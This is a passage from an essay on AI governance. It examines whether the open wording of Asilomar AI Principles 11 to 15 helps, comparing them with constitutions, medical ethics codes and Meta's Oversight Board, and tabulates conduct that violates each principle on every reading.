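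The complaint that the Institute neglected existing harms fits the five principles badly, because Principles 12 to 15 address surveillance and inequality, two of the harms Blue and Hogan have in mind. The complaint about control is stronger, but precise wording from the same invited group would have made that problem worse. If the participants had defined "shared broadly" as a free retraining course, people outside the conference would have found it harder to argue for anything more. Open wording leaves them free to argue, but they also need a place where somebody has to listen.

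### When open wording helps

Constitutions, medicine and the Good Friday Agreement suggest that open wording is likely to do more good than harm when there is a body to interpret the text, a public record of its decisions, a date for revising the text, and some conduct that violates the text on every reading. Without the last condition, people could excuse anything by choosing a convenient meaning.

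The Asilomar principles have no body to interpret them, and Gizmodo noted at the time that they had no provision for enforcement or updating. An interpreting body doesn't need the force of law. Meta's Oversight Board, for example, applies broad values such as safety and dignity to disputed posts on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta has agreed to follow its decisions on individual posts. But Meta created the board and pays for it through a trust. If the Future of Life Institute chose the interpreters, Blue and Hogan's objection would apply to those interpreters too.

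The principles have no record of cases either. Mittelstadt describes how people in hospitals rarely reason directly from high-level principles and rely more on policies and precedents. The participants at Asilomar could have started such a record by voting on ten examples. They might have agreed that a shop should not reveal a teenager's pregnancy to her family, even if they couldn't agree on what privacy is. They would also have learned which examples divided them.

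The list also has no date for revision. The American Medical Association's first code of ethics, from 1847, concentrated on professional conduct and doctors' paternalistic duty to do good, while later versions gave patients' autonomy much more weight. The Institute produced a narrower version of Principles 14 and 15 for the United Nations in 2023 but did not change the original list.

The principles do better on the last condition, at least in part. For each of the five principles, the table gives an example that fails on every reading discussed so far.

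| Principle | What fails on every reading | Who has violated the principle |
|---|---|---|
| 11, Human Values | A foreign company's AI deletes whatever a community writes in its own language, against the wishes of the community and its government | The company |
| 12, Personal Privacy | An app refuses to show people what they typed about themselves | The app's operator |
| 13, Liberty and Privacy | An official uses AI on phone records to find and jail a personal enemy who has broken no law | The official |
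| 14, Shared Benefit | AI as a whole leaves everybody worse off | Nobody in particular |
| 15, Shared Prosperity | One owner keeps all the wealth from AI, and nobody else has a chance to earn any | Nobody in particular |

Principles 11 to 13 rule out some conduct on any reading, though mostly conduct that few people would defend. Principles 14 and 15 rule out only outcomes, because neither specifies who must ensure that benefits are shared.
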